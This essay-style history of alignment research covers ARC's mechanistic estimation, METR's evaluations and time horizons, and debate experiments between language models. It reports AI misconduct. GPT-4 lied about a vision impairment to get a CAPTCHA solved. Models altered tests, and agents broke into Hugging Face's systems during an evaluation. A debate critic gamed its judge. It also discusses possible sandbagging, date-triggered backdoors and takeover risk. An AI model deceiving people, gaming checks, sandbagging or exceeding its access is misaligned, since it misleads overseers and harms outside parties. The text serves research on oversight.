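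The Alignment Research Center proposes using heuristic arguments, which give a best guess about a quantity based on how a calculation is structured. Its *Research update* gives the example of SHA-256, a function that scrambles data for security. Nobody has proved whether any 256-bit input produces an output of 256 zeros, and there are too many inputs to try them all. But if the outputs behave like random numbers, each of the 2²⁵⁶ inputs has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of producing all zeros, so the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Unlike a proof, this estimate can turn out to be wrong, and someone who finds a pattern in SHA-256 can improve it.

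A small circuit shows how such a correction works. It takes three random bits, a, b and c, each equally likely to be 0 or 1.

- Gate X gives 1 if a and b are both 1.
- Gate Y gives 1 if a and c are both 1.
- The final gate gives 1 if X and Y both do.

X and Y each give 1 a quarter of the time. If they were independent, both would give 1, and so would the circuit, in ¼ × ¼ = 1/16 of cases.

They aren't independent, because both use a. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus a correction, the covariance:

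E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y] + Cov(X, Y).

Each gate's average rises from ¼ to ½ when a is 1 and falls to zero when a is 0. Both averages therefore change by ¼ in the same direction, and the product of the two changes is 1/16 in either case, so the covariance is 1/16. Adding it to the first estimate gives 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8, which is correct because the circuit gives 1 only when all three bits are 1.

The calculation was done without running the circuit. Trying a thousand random inputs would also have given about 125 ones, but it would not have shown that the shared input doubled the figure. ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it is derived from a system's structure and never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a crude argument gives an average output of zero for a network with 20-bit inputs, and a hundred trial inputs then all give 1. Someone who relies on samples will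 now estimate an average of 1. In a mechanistic estimate, only those hundred inputs change to 1 and the other million or so stay at zero, for an average of about 0.0001, until somebody supplies a reason to expect ones elsewhere.

This approach suits models that might behave well only during testing. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No number of ordinary tests would reveal this, but the mechanism that checks the date has to be somewhere in the network.

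### Competing with random samples

For its first few years, the Alignment Research Center had no clear way to tell whether its estimates were good enough. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) set a standard. To align a model, developers could build a detector that labels outputs as catastrophic or harmless, search for inputs that lead to outputs labeled catastrophic, and train the model to avoid such outputs. This requires a good estimate of how often catastrophes happen, and if they happen once in a quintillion inputs, sampling won't find any. But suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Someone who knows that all three are required and independent can estimate each event's probability from about a million samples and multiply the estimates, which takes about three million samples instead of a quintillion.

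ARC conjectures, in what it calls the matching sampling principle, that every network has some structure an algorithm can use to estimate its average output. For any network, there should be an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that lets the algorithm estimate this average at least as accurately as random sampling can in the same computing time. If outputs typically vary by 1, random sampling with 10,000 samples has an error of about 0.01, so the algorithm's error should be no larger than that. To rule out explanations that simply contain the answer, ARC requires the algorithm to do well on average over a large set of randomly chosen questions about the network, too many for the explanation to answer in advance.

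The explanation is meant for the algorithm to use, and people may understand it no better than they understand the network. Most other researchers who study the insides of neural networks look for an explanation that a person can understand, even if it covers only part of what the network does.

ARC reported in 2025 that it could compete with sampling on several problems that don't involve training. These included estimating how much of a high-dimensional space satisfies a set of random constraints and how often random inputs satisfy a random logical formula. ARC also had a working algorithm for networks with random weights, but only a sketch of a proof.

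Wu, Lecomte and colleagues gave the proof the next year in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). Christiano and Jacob Hilton, who gave the talk on rare failures, were the senior authors. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple kind of neural network. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the layer below by its weights, adds up the results, and usually replaces a negative total with zero. The task is to estimate the network's average output when the inputs follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.

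1. The algorithm starts from what it knows about the inputs. Each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and they are independent.
2. It uses the weights to calculate the averages and covariances of the sums in the first layer.
3. It estimates how replacing negative sums with zero changes these figures. A sum that follows a bell curve around 0 with a variance of 1, for instance, has an average of about 0.40 afterwards.
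4. It repeats this for every layer, and the average at the end is the estimate.

This is the same calculation as for the circuit, but with hundreds of units instead of two gates. For more accuracy, the algorithm also tracks relationships among three or four units at once, which statisticians measure with cumulants.

In theory, the best version of the algorithm reaches the same error as sampling but is faster by a factor equal to the network's width, the number of units in each layer. The proof covers networks of fixed depth whose units apply polynomial functions, and the full speed-up holds only when the estimate must be quite accurate. The team tested the algorithm on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, which used the standard rule of replacing negative sums with zero. It was more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation, across amounts spanning seven orders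 of magnitude, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations to reach the same accuracy.

The advantage was larger for rare events. A million samples are almost useless for estimating the probability of an output that occurs once in 100 million inputs. With a similar amount of computing, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities that low with an error under 30%, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. The researchers also used their estimates to train one small network to imitate another, which worked, but no better than ordinary training.

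According to the same post, the algorithm is often slower than sampling on real hardware because nobody has tried to optimise it. It also works less well than sampling on deep networks. Irving was one of two people thanked in the post for comments.

### From random networks to trained ones

Random networks are unusually easy to estimate because any two units in a layer are almost independent. A calculation that assumes independence therefore starts close to the truth and needs only small corrections. Training removes this near-independence by creating particular relationships among many units at once, and an algorithm that tracks only pairs, triples and quadruples may miss the ones that matter. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. If an explanation could be updated after each step of training, it would stay accurate to the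 end, but nobody has shown how to update it.

Hilton's team estimated how often trained language models with one to four layers produce rare outputs. Extrapolating from the models' internal activity worked better than plain sampling, but importance sampling gave the best estimates. It searches for inputs that produce the rare output, runs the model on them, and corrects for how unusual those inputs are.

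In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes several gaps in its work. "Mechanistic" has no formal definition. ARC has no nontrivial example in which it fully understands how to describe a trained network's structure and use that description in an estimate, and Winer would take continued failure to find one as a serious warning. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that someone reading its code could learn only what it does. If a finished network's workings can be hidden in this way, ARC would have to apply its methods during training. The estimates would also need some model of what people type, because users' questions don't follow a bell curve.

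The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed to tell a real diamond from an apparent one by the mechanism behind the model's prediction. In training, the cameras show a diamond because there is one. If a later prediction comes about in a different way, that is a reason for suspicion, even though the video looks the same. Winer writes that he couldn't begin to explain how this would work in detail. The approach is mostly on hold while the group works on explaining why models do well at all.

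This programme retains little of amplification, keeping only two of the five components of the 2018 proposals, the ambition to reach beyond what a person can check and a kind of decomposition. Winer describes mechanistic methods as breaking a frightening object into pieces that are too simple to be dangerous and can't conspire with each other. But an algorithm combines the pieces, and no person judges them. People decide only which outcomes count as good, which Winer considers the most neglected part of the agenda. Researchers have so far trained models against mechanistic estimates only in small demonstrations. ARC hopes to make honesty unnecessary by calculating what a model will do without asking it, rather than relying on the claim that honesty wins an argument.

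### A backup plan

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, after heading safety at the US government's AI institute. He explained his return in *Returning to ARC* (2026), where he guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

He sorts most current research into three kinds and describes how each could fail. Some researchers try to influence what models learn from their training, but capable models may always end up doing whatever earns reward. Others monitor models and try to block harmful actions, which stops working once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even after an AI adviser has pointed it out. A third group tries to detect misalignment, but may find only problems that nobody can fix.

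Christiano doesn't mention debate or amplification in the post, but the limit on monitoring applies to both. He worries that people won't be able to tell an assistant that has found a real threat from one that is raising a false alarm. The judges of the physics debates had the same problem with obfuscated arguments.

In November 2026, Christiano was equally guarded about methods that try to improve the reward. He argued in the Hinton Lectures, a public series, that current training produces models that pursue high scores, and that penalties for cheating sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. In the version he published with Wiblin, he called the available fixes "promising but partial". Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises an interview from the same month in which Christiano said he expects better graders and repairs to faulty rewards to help for the next few generations of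 models. He doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. This is close to Irving's view that models can grade each other's work up to a point.

Patel adds that the hope is for AI systems to find the solution themselves as AI research speeds up. Christiano doesn't want to depend on that. He expects that period to be chaotic, with little human attention to spare, and thinks AI systems may still produce conceptual research that looks good in the short term but isn't. He would prefer to do some of the thinking in advance. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, introduced the lectures by calling ARC's work "a theoretical backup plan for alignment in case today's methods completely fail."

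The need for a backup depends on how bad a failure would be, and Christiano's estimates of the danger are high. He said in an interview that building AI as fast as possible would make a takeover about 50% likely, though he called any such number a subjective opinion. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who covered the interview in his newsletter thezvi, takes the danger seriously but lists milder outcomes. For example, a system that seizes control of its own reward might then stop pursuing anything else, or its developers might notice in time.

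The backup plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a computer does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks very likely because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found explanations eventually. The second is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network was, and he gives this less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He estimates that its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of a takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%, which he considers an exceptionally large reduction for a small group to achieve.

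In 2021, Christiano expected to know by the end of 2022 whether the theory was making progress. He now says that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months. The new deadline is easier to hold him to because ARC can test whether an estimate for a trained network beats sampling, whereas it could always look for another ELK proposal after one failed.

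## Barnes and the move from debate to capability measurement at METR

While Christiano worked on theory at the Alignment Research Center, Barnes ran a team there that tested finished models. The two had started the team in 2022 as ARC Evals, and in December 2023 it became METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a separate nonprofit. Both dates come from *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, The Transcript Desk's interview with Barnes and her colleague David Rein. Besides her debate work, Barnes had spent time at DeepMind and had already evaluated new models, according to Filan's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024).

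A judge in a debate must decide whether to believe an answer. METR asks what a model could do if it tried, and whether its developer's precautions would stop it. Measuring ability lets researchers postpone deciding whether to trust the model. If it can't copy itself to another company's servers, for example, they don't need to know whether it is telling the truth about its plans.

Barnes gave her reasons for this work in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. She expected that most people would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI takeover just to get AI's benefits sooner, yet she said companies could train very dangerous models without the public finding out. She said evaluations are meant to catch a new model that turns out to be more capable than anyone expected.

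In 2020, Barnes and Christiano concluded that further debates between people were not the best way to study obfuscated arguments. That conclusion is the closest thing to an explanation of why she gave up debate.

Barnes explained that she preferred a nonprofit because evaluators inside a company are always rushing to finish before the next release, and government teams have political constraints and may not survive a change of administration, while METR can work on whatever matters most. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no payment for its evaluations, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. Barnes wrote in an online comment that she had sold all her OpenAI shares to avoid a conflict of interest. When she left OpenAI, she had also signed an agreement not to disparage the company, which she later understood to be probably unenforceable.

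### GPT-4 and the first scaling policies

OpenAI let ARC Evals test early versions of GPT-4 before releasing the model in March 2023. The team wanted to know whether GPT-4 could make money, copy itself to new servers and avoid shutdown, and concluded that it could not, although they had no way to train the model further for these tasks. OpenAI's technical report describes an episode in which GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

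A test like this is more useful if the developer has said in advance how it will respond to a bad result. A responsible scaling policy is a developer's public statement of which capabilities would make a model dangerous and which precautions those capabilities require. ARC Evals promoted the idea and advised Anthropic, which published the first such policy in September 2023. Anthropic modelled its safety levels on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle viruses. Barnes liked the comparison because a laboratory needs its airflow protection for as long as the virus is in the building.

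Barnes thought companies paid too much attention to testing just before release. By then a thief could already steal the model, employees could misuse it, and the company would have spent so much on training that it would be reluctant to leave the model unused. She wanted developers to estimate the danger before training and check again partway through. A developer planning to use ten times as much computing power as before could pause at three times and run the tests. She also suggested, as "a bit of a hot take", that testing before release could do harm if it delayed when outsiders first saw what a model could do.

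Barnes also wanted the tests to measure the most that anyone could easily get a model to do, not only what it does in the product customers will use. Someone who stole the model could remove its safeguards and cheaply train it on dangerous material.

### Measuring ability in hours

A threshold is only useful if people can tell when a model is approaching it. Barnes said ordinary benchmarks were poor at showing this because a model with a very high score in competitive programming might still fail at a simple task from her own job. METR therefore measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time.

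METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which uses over a hundred tasks. An invented example with four tasks shows how it works.

1. Specialists do the tasks against the clock. Three of them finish one task in 40, 60 and 90 minutes. METR takes the geometric mean, here the cube root of 40 × 60 × 90, which is 60 minutes. The other three tasks take people 15 minutes, 4 hours and 16 hours.
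2. A model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve, which here falls from near 100% towards zero as the tasks get longer.
4. The 50% time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

| Time a person needs | Model's successes in six attempts | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6 | over 99% |
| 1 hour | 5 | 85% |
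| 4 hours | 1 | 15% |
| 16 hours | 0 | under 1% |

If t is the time a person needs in hours, the curve that best fits these results is approximately

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/2)^2.5).

The curve crosses 50% at two hours, so that is the model's 50% time horizon, even though none of the tasks was that long. Its 80% horizon is about 70 minutes.

The time horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long it can work by itself. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon may succeed consistently at some two-hour tasks and fail consistently at others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

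GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023. In December 2025, METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 49 minutes, though its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. In February 2026, METR estimated about 14 and a half hours for Claude Opus 4.6, then lowered this to about 12 after correcting a mistake in its curve fitting. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 but could say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours. Horizons doubled about every seven months over 2019 to 2025 as a whole, but every three or four months since 2024.

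### What the hours leave out

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In the example, a model that succeeded in all 24 attempts would have no failures to show where the curve should fall, so its horizon could be 20 hours or 200. The real measurements have the same problem when too few tasks are hard enough for the best models. When METR listed the gaps in its tracker, there was no value for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, and METR warns readers not to treat the tracker as a complete record of the most capable models.

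The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions, and a program can usually score the result. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole. In one experiment summarised in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests.

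The human times are also biased. The specialists know the subject but not the particular project, like a contractor on the first day, so METR thinks they probably take longer than someone who does the same work in a regular job. An eight-hour horizon therefore represents much less work than an experienced employee does in a day. But Barnes pointed out that the comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because METR picks a suitable expert for each task, while a single model has to do them all.

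METR also excludes work that people could easily split up. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them at once. By the same rule, the search through a 1,024-line log file, which suits both debate and amplification, would count as a very short task. Time horizons measure the kind of work that critics of task decomposition said would not split into separate parts, such as repairing a complicated system where each repair exposes another fault.

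### Deciding what counts as cheating

A scoring program can't always distinguish doing the task from finding a way around it. Suppose that, in the example, the program had recorded five successes on the four-hour task instead of one, and that the model had altered the tests in four of them. The horizon is still two hours if METR counts those four attempts as failures, but counting them as successes and refitting the curve raises it to about five hours.

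METR looks for such attempts with language models and keyword searches, and some staff also check by hand. Several people then review the suspicious ones and decide whether to change the score. Debate was meant to solve the problem these reviewers face, which is judging work by a system that may know more about the task than they do. They may also never see an attempt that cheated too subtly for the searches to detect. The language model that flags suspicious attempts serves much the same purpose as OpenAI's CriticGPT. Unlike in debate, no second model defends the attempt, and the first is not rewarded for persuading the reviewer.

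Cheating can also affect systems outside the test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

A model might also fail on purpose. Barnes told 80,000 Hours that she began to worry about this when OpenAI released models that reason at length in private before they answer. Such a model could recognise one of METR's tests, conclude that OpenAI would prefer a low score for dangerous abilities, and do a mediocre job. She did not think this was very likely. But a weak model and a dangerous one pretending to be weak would get the same result, so the evaluators would be relying on their prior belief that models don't pretend.

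Access to a model's written reasoning helps only if the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. Barnes had seen examples published by OpenAI in which the reasoning drifted into odd shorthand and half-sentences. If developers also penalise reasoning that looks suspicious, a model may learn to write harmless-looking text while using it to work out something else. In November 2026, METR researchers compared 19 tests of alignment with 36 tests of capability and found that recent models were increasingly able to distinguish the two kinds, often because the setting looked fake.

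### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

As models approached the thresholds, METR spent more of its time judging whether developers' precautions and arguments were good enough. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) lists capabilities, risk assessment and the monitoring of AI behaviour as its main lines of work. In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR saw an unredacted draft and welcomed Anthropic's openness, but said its own review methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game them.

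METR (2026) was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, finding that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR thought the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

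From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR itself studied Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the speedup was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

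METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with a lot of uncertainty. In informal polls, staff had estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Most of the help still came from AI working as an assistant.

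The result matters because of Anthropic's scaling policy. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the current version sets a threshold that Anthropic reaches when progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, writes that Anthropic plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. Anthropic said in August that it had not reached the threshold, and later told prospective investors that it might do so imminently. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

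METR's range runs from well below a doubling to well above one, so it doesn't settle the matter. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement, and the earlier period used for comparison may have been unusually slow. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR did conclude that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

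Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. That is somewhat reassuring, but readers still have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR itself says often had several plausible interpretations.

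### What METR owes to the debate experiments

Of the practices Barnes may have brought to METR, testing tasks on people is the most obvious. At OpenAI her team had stopped using cheap online judges because they rushed. She told 80,000 Hours that she had long urged people to supply good human data for alignment research, and that the commercial suppliers had either turned METR down or seemed unlikely to be good enough. She thought METR's willingness to do this tedious work gave it an advantage over companies and universities, where researchers would rather make their algorithms cleverer. Human trials also expose confusing instructions and missing software, which would otherwise look like failures by the model.

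Barnes did not attribute any of this to debate, and debate is not the only possible source. Rein, who co-wrote the time horizon paper, had already created GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions meant to be hard to answer even with a search engine. Most people who build such tests need experts to try them.

METR's work also resembles the debate research in its search for ways to cheat. Barnes's debaters invented tactics for the dishonest side, and the team wrote rules against the ones that worked. METR's staff have attacked the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. But attacking a system to find its weaknesses is ordinary practice in computer security, so the similarity alone doesn't show that METR learned it from the debate research.

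Participants' behavior has also repeatedly complicated METR's experiments. To find out how much AI speeds up programmers, METR had developers propose tasks and then allowed AI on only some of them. METR (2026) reports that developers chose tasks with this in mind, and quotes one who would find it painful to have AI forbidden. If people hold back the tasks on which AI helps most, the study will underestimate its benefit. METR planned shorter, more intensive experiments, in which it would be easier to get participants to follow the rules. The physics debates went through similar revisions, though these are common in research on people.

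METR's work retains little of the 2018 proposals. It does not train models to be honest, and its tests include no argument that honesty wins. The tests still depend on people, because the time people take on tasks sets the scale and people settle disputed scores. But the proposals were meant to handle work beyond what a judge could check, and METR mostly chooses tasks whose results a program can check.

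## Debate experiments between language models

Barnes and Christiano stopped running debates between people, but other researchers took up the idea. From 2022 they tested debate on questions with known answers and, unlike the OpenAI team, published figures on how well the judges did. The debaters were people at first, and language models replaced them as the models improved.

### A story the judge can't read

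Most of the early studies used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Parrish and colleagues published two studies in 2022, the first with one turn of debate and the second with two. The arguments did not make human judges significantly more accurate in either study.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had more success with skilled human debaters. The debaters had the whole text, while the judges could read only the passages that the debaters quoted. The team compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge asks questions. Judges were more accurate after debates. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of their mistakes in consultancies arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. Debates between copies of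 GPT-4 did not improve judges' accuracy.

Khan and colleagues got better results from language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They made the debaters more persuasive without training them, by having them write several versions of a speech and keeping the one that did best with a judge. Weaker judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive.

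All these judges lacked information, which makes the results hard to interpret. Suppose the question is whether a ship's captain knew that his cargo was stolen. One debater says he didn't, and quotes a line in which he signs for the crates without opening them. The other quotes a line from ten pages later in which he pays the thief. The judge now gets the answer right, but she could have done just as well by reading the story herself. Someone who oversees a more capable system is often in a different position, because she may have the whole proof or program and still be unable to tell whether it is correct.

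Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added problems in mathematics, programming, logic and image interpretation, in which no text was hidden from the judge. The judges were also models, weaker than the debaters. The study compared debate with consultancy and with direct answering, in which the judge works alone. On the problems without hidden text, debate's lead over consultancy shrank and debate did not consistently beat direct answering, which suggests that much of its earlier benefit came from hiding the text.

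Consultancy can also be very easy for debate to beat. In these studies, the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who believes the adviser in 90% of sessions is right 90% of the time when the adviser argues for the right answer, and 10% of the time when it argues for the wrong one. That averages 50%, the same as guessing. Julian Michael said in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the AI judge in an earlier study had been about this gullible. In open consultancy, the adviser picks the answer it will defend. If it picks the right one 75% of the time, the same judge scores 70%, so debate has a much higher score to beat.

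Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a judge to be harder to fool. They then trained a Llama model to win debates against itself, again about stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge became more accurate as the debater got better at winning, but not as consultants became more skilled.

Anthropic had worked on a similar design, although its 2022 papers had left debate for future work. Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a judge that trained extensively on questions with known answers and read each debate in full. Barnes's team had narrowed every round to one disputed claim. Anthropic dropped that restriction to make the process less brittle, and accepted that some questions would then take enormous resources to settle or become impossible to settle.

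### When nothing is hidden

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave the judge both the whole problem and the proposed solution. They used 976 programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver has to work out an abstract rule from examples and apply it to a new grid.

1. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution.
2. Another copy of that model, the critic, decides whether it agrees.
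3. Both make two speeches. Neither sees what the other is saying in the same round.
4. A weaker model judges whether the solution is correct.

Elasky and colleagues compared debate with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution and nobody replies. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. If three-quarters of the solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 75% but a macro-F1 of 43%.

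| Task | Debater, and share it solves alone | Judge, and share it solves alone | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | Qwen3-4B, 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B, 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, 60.5% | Claude Opus 4.5, 28.8% | 15.7 |

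The three large gains are statistically significant, though the programming gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In those three pairings, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected almost no more of the right ones. Approving fewer wrong solutions matters for training because rewarding them teaches a model to produce more of them.

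Elasky and colleagues think debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checks what the critic says. For example, a critic might name an input on which a program fails, and a good judge would work through that input. Without a critic, the judge gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, that fell to 16% to 31%, and the judge mostly summarised what the two sides had said. The researchers treat their explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings.

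This is a mild form of debate because the critic is free to agree. A reader of the team's follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, objected that the setup "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with some extra help. The researchers conceded that it was not adversarial.

Engels, Baek and colleagues also found that the judge's ability mattered in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025). In debates about the trick questions in TruthfulQA, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters didn't win more often. The researchers also tested three other contests between an overseer and a stronger model, including one about hidden backdoors in code. For a given gap in ability, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but it succeeded less often in all four contests as the gap widened.

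### Judges who start out wrong

The judges in Michael's study began with no strong opinion. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) instead recruited judges with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19. A debate between two AI systems raised these judges' accuracy on factual claims by 6.9 percentage points, to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 points. Language models playing the role of similar judges reached 78.5% with debate.

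In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological developments as topics because most people know little about them. For the topic of supersonic air travel, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or concerned only exploratory research. Someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed will favour the second answer. The researchers picked judges so that about half began with the wrong general belief. The debaters knew more than the judges but had no private text, and each had three turns of up to 100 words.

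Across all conditions, 507 people took part. For the last two rows of the table, the researchers combined individual answers into group decisions afterwards.

| What the judges saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, each person judging alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

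The rise in accuracy after debate is statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. With two possible answers, people who guessed afresh would have gone from 41% to about 50%, which is perhaps half of the increase. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy, and in groups that small, a nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. The higher scores from voting make the result more promising, since several independent judges can cancel out each other's mistakes. Discussion did not improve scores in a separate condition, where small groups scored 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after discussing it.

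Models were less reliable judges of the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These mixed results conflict with the good results Rahman's team had from AI judges. The two teams used different topics and gave models their beliefs in different ways, which may explain the conflict. Still, a developer can't assume that debate will help whichever model it uses as the judge.

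Carro and colleagues also had panels of three AI judges discuss a debate before deciding. They had instructed some of the judges to hold a false belief about the topic. When all three were copies of one model, an outnumbered judge gave in 26% of the time when right and 18% of the time when wrong. The researchers suggest that this could challenge the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The challenge is weak because the instructions may have made some judges stubborn, and the pattern reversed on panels made up of different models.

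An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), gives the 2018 claim some support. The researchers used subjective questions and first recorded what each model believed. Models persuaded judges more often when they argued for their own view. But in side-by-side comparisons, their arguments against their own view scored higher for clarity and relevance than their arguments for it. The second speaker also had an unfair advantage when the debaters took turns, so the 2026 team had both speak at once.

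### Training debaters to win

All of the 2025 and 2026 experiments above used models that had already been trained. The 2018 proposal was to train models through debate, and a judge who can handle today's arguments may not be able to handle those of a model that has learned to persuade her. Two teams trained debaters by reinforcement learning in 2026, both on mathematics problems and with a weaker model as the judge.

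Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model both to propose solutions to problems and to критique them. The judge was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For comparison, the team trained one model with no critic and another whose reward came from the answer key.

Debate training produced better solutions than training without a critic, but worse ones than training on the answer key. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. In one version of the game, the critic first said that the solution appeared correct, then denounced it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The proposer still kept improving, apparently because good solutions remained more likely to be accepted than bad ones. These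 results come from a single training run of each kind, and Wells and colleagues put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the comparison.

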